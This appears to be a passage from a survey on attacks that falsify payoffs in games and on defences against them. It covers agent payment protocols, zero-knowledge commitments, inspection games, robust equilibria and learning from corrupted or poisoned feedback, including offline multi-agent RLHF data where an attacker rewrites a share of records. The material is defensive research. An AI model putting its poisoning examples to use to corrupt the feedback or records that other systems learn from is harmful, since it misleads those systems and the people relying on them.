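Agent payment systems already use such codes for individual purchases. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses the security of Google's Agent Payments Protocol. The merchant signs the checkout, and the customer's authorisations for the purchase and the payment each carry a code computed from that checkout. If the codes differ, the authorisations are for different checkouts. The protocol also keeps signed records for disputes. However, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that the signatures do not show that the purchase matched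 the customer's request and help only where merchants have adopted the system.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled four of these protocols in Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols. Where a security property failed, they identified the missing link between stages and verified a strengthened version. They conclude that an authorisation must stay consistent with its economic effects from one stage to the next. For example, a signed price gives little protection if someone can change the fee at settlement.

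Players may also want proof that the operator will not change the rules later, while the operator wants to keep its costs or reserve prices secret. A trusted intermediary could hold the rules but might leak them. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, recount that Goethe left a secret reserve price for a poem with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher. They instead use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The operator commits to hidden rules and proves that they have a stated property, such as rewarding honest bids. Afterwards, it proves that the outcome followed from those rules.

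The guarantee depends on standard assumptions about which computations are infeasible, and it has a small chance of failing. Honest participants need about as much computing power as they would with public rules. But committing to rules doesn't guarantee that they are harmless, because an attacker who controls the operator can commit to High-High payoffs and correctly prove that High is dominant.

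### Making an attack unprofitable

A defender can also succeed without catching every attack. Han and colleagues suggest that checking diligently for small changes raises the attacker's cost, possibly until the attacker's best option is to leave the payoffs unchanged.

Suppose the supplier gains 10 a month from making High-High the only equilibrium and spends 6.03 a month to do it. Whenever the regulator checks, it finds the change and reverses it before the supplier benefits. If the regulator checks in a share p of months, the supplier earns 10(1 − p) − 6.03 a month on average from the attack, which is negative once p reaches 40%. If the regulator also fines the supplier 10 each time it finds the change, checking in 20% of months is enough to make the attack lose money on average.

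The regulator also has to decide whether checking is worthwhile, so this is an inspection game. Suppose a check costs 1, an undetected attack does 5 of harm, and there is no fine. If neither side can see the other's plans, the only equilibrium is mixed. The regulator checks in 39.7% of months, the supplier attacks in 20%, and the regulator loses an average of 1 a month. If the regulator can instead commit publicly to checking in 40% of months, the supplier never attacks, and the regulator's average cost falls to 0.4 a month. The regulator has to keep paying this even though no attacks occur, because attacking becomes profitable again as soon as the checks stop.

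Players could also monitor each other. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players agree on mixed strategies but see only the resulting actions. They run statistical tests on the history of play and start a punishment if a test indicates that someone has broken the agreement. This would be a risky response to payoff attacks, because a seller whose records had been falsified would appear to its rival to be cheating. An attacker might therefore be able to provoke a punishment as well as a change of price.

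### Planning for payoffs that may be wrong

Players can choose strategies that allow for a possible attack instead of trying to detect one. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) studies players who consider a set of possible payoff tables and judge each strategy by its lowest expected payoff across the set. At a robust Nash equilibrium, no player can improve this worst-case payoff by deviating alone. The worst-case payoff equals the expected payoff in the stated table minus the largest expected shortfall that the set allows.

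This caution has no effect if every entry may be wrong by the same amount d. The probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1, so the penalty is d for every strategy, and subtracting the same amount from each doesn't change their ranking. Sellers who received the table with every payoff altered by 1.01 would compare 6 with 5.98 instead of 7.01 with 6.99, and would still price High.

Caution helps when players trust some payoffs more than others. Suppose the sellers know the payoffs for Low exactly, and the supplier falsifies only those for High, raising 6 to 8.01 and 1 to 3.01. Sellers who subtract 2.01 from the High payoffs to allow for error get 6 and 1 again, and price Low. The same caution can reduce their earnings when nobody is attacking. If a genuine rebate raised the High payoffs by 3, to 9 and 4, the cautious sellers would value them at 6.99 and 1.99 and still price Low, earning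 3 each instead of the 9 each they would earn if both priced High.

Finding a robust equilibrium can be hard even when the stated game is zero-sum. The worst payoff table for one player may differ from the worst for the other, so the two effectively play a general-sum game. McMahan and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-hard in general, so it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary general-sum game. The problem becomes tractable when each player's penalty splits into one part for each player's strategy, as it does for several common uncertainty sets. With some of these sets, players hedge by spreading probability over several actions because this reduces their penalty.

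Two other approaches allow for uncertainty about payoffs or about opponents' behaviour. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) examines when one strategy profile can remain an approximate equilibrium across a range of payoffs in games that move between states. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) propose equilibria that protect players against unexpected behaviour by their opponents. These equilibria take no more computation to find than Nash equilibria and often gave players higher payoffs in experiments. They could help a seller whose rival has received falsified records, but they do not correct errors in the seller's own records.

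### Learning from corrupted feedback

Players who learn by repeated play can limit the damage from false reports if the total falsification is small. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2024), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, give an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games in which the first player's total regret is at most a constant times

*√((log(k₁k₂) + C₁ + C₂) log k₁) + C₁.*

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two players' numbers of actions. C₁ and C₂ measure corruption, each adding up the errors in one player's observed payoffs and that player's own departures from the algorithm. The players do not need to know C₁ or C₂ in advance. Suppose payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and an attacker shifts one player's observed payoffs by 1 during 1,000 of a million rounds. This adds regret on the order of 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per round.

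This protection barely weakens the guarantees when there is no attack. In the zero-sum case, the bound is slightly better than the earlier one of log(k₁k₂), and neither grows with the number of rounds. For general-sum games, Tsuchiya and colleagues match the best earlier bound without corruption, but their worst-case bound is larger by a factor of √k for k actions, or about 3.2 for ten actions. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) also gives bounds that grow with only the square root of an opponent's deviations, and notes that linear growth with a player's own corruption is unavoidable.

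The attack by Ma and colleagues on the two sellers counts as heavy corruption by this measure. Once both price High, the designer pays nothing but still lowers the payoff for undercutting from 8 to 5. Tsuchiya and colleagues' learners observe the expected payoff of every action, so this change counts as an error of 3 in every round. After a million rounds the total is 3 million, and the bound no longer guarantees low average regret. If the penalty for undercutting is real, the sellers are right to respond to it, and regret should be measured with the changed payoffs.

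*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) covers players who learn from stored records when an attacker can arbitrarily rewrite a share ε of the data. Each record shows two plays of a Markov game and which one each player preferred. The method estimates the payoffs with a statistical procedure that resists corrupted records. It then computes optimistic and pessimistic values for each strategy and chooses the profile with the smallest estimated gain from deviating.

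Protection against corrupted records depends on how much of the game the records cover. The bound on the error due to corruption is nearly proportional to ε, the corrupted share of the records, if they cover the whole game, but proportional to √ε if they cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by one player at a time. Cutting the corrupted share from 1% to 0.01% reduces this bound almost a hundredfold with full coverage and tenfold with limited coverage. Lengthening the game from one step to ten multiplies it by 10 with full coverage and by about 316 with limited coverage.

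Even when no records are corrupted, the usual error from limited data remains. A bigger problem is that both methods for finding a Nash equilibrium are computationally intractable. Nika and colleagues get a faster method by settling for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which keeps the √ε guarantee but requires the players to coordinate.

The bounds also get worse as coverage of the relevant actions gets thinner, and an attacker has most reason to strike where coverage is thin. In the penalty-kick example, altering three of the 28 records (11%) was enough. If more records of rare combinations were collected, an attacker would have to falsify more of them.
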